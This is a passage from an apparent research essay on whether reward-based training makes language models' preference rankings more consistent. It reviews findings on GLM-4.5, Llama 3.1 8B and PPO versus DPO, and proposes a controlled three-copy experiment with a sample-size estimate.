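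The ladder study included one pretrained model, GLM-4.5, but its scores before and after further training aren't comparable. It passed on 10.1% of curves before and 79.5% after, but the researchers scored the pretrained model by the probabilities it gave to each answer and the finished one by what it wrote. The pretrained model's curves were also orderly but tended to slope the wrong way, so that better outcomes won less often. It may have treated the prompt as text to continue rather than as a request to choose the better outcome. Even a fair comparison would not isolate the effect of training on a reward, because the later training also included imitating example answers.

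Mazeika and colleagues showed that imitation alone can greatly change how a model ranks options. They trained Llama 3.1 8B to match the choices of a simulated citizens' assembly, using about 10,000 questions and no reward. Its agreement with the assembly on new questions rose from 73.2% to 90.6%. The link between its ranking and its answers to open questions weakened slightly, as it named its highest-utility option 30.0% of the time, down from 36.6%.

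*Value Drifts* (2025) comes closest to the missing comparison. It tracks the stances that models take on contested topics during later training. PPO, a reinforcement learning method that uses a reward model, largely preserved the stances that models had acquired by imitating examples. Direct preference optimisation, which trains on pairs of better and worse answers without a separate reward model, could amplify a stance that the model already tended to take. This fits the view that what a model learned before the reward matters most. But each stance is only one preference, and a model could keep all its stances while the trade-offs between them became more or less stable.

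To isolate the reward's effect, researchers could take one open model already trained to imitate examples and train three copies of it for the same number of updates on the same prompts. The first copy would receive the normal reward. The second would receive the same rewards shuffled among its answers to each prompt, so they didn't indicate which answer was better. The third would imitate the first copy's highest-scoring answers and receive no reward. Each version would need several random seeds.

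The researchers would save checkpoints during training and test them and the original pretrained model with the same questions, format and scoring. The pretrained model would get a few worked examples so that it could follow the task. The tests would include ladders, changes such as the gift card, and incentives for good work, on subjects the reward never covered. To control for skill, the researchers would compare checkpoints that were equally good at ordering two versions side by side.

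If the first copy became more consistent than the second, the cause would be the information in the reward, not just the extra training. If the third copy improved as much as the first, the content of the good answers would explain the gain without anything specific to reinforcement learning. If only the first copy improved, the gain would be due to reward training.

The experiment would probably need more than 100 ladders, because the 30 curves from one ladder share the same seven versions and may pass or fail together. In the worst case, 100 ladders give only 100 independent results, so a pass rate near 50% would have a standard error of 5 percentage points. The difference between two checkpoints could have a standard error of about 7 points, although testing both on the same ladders should reduce it.
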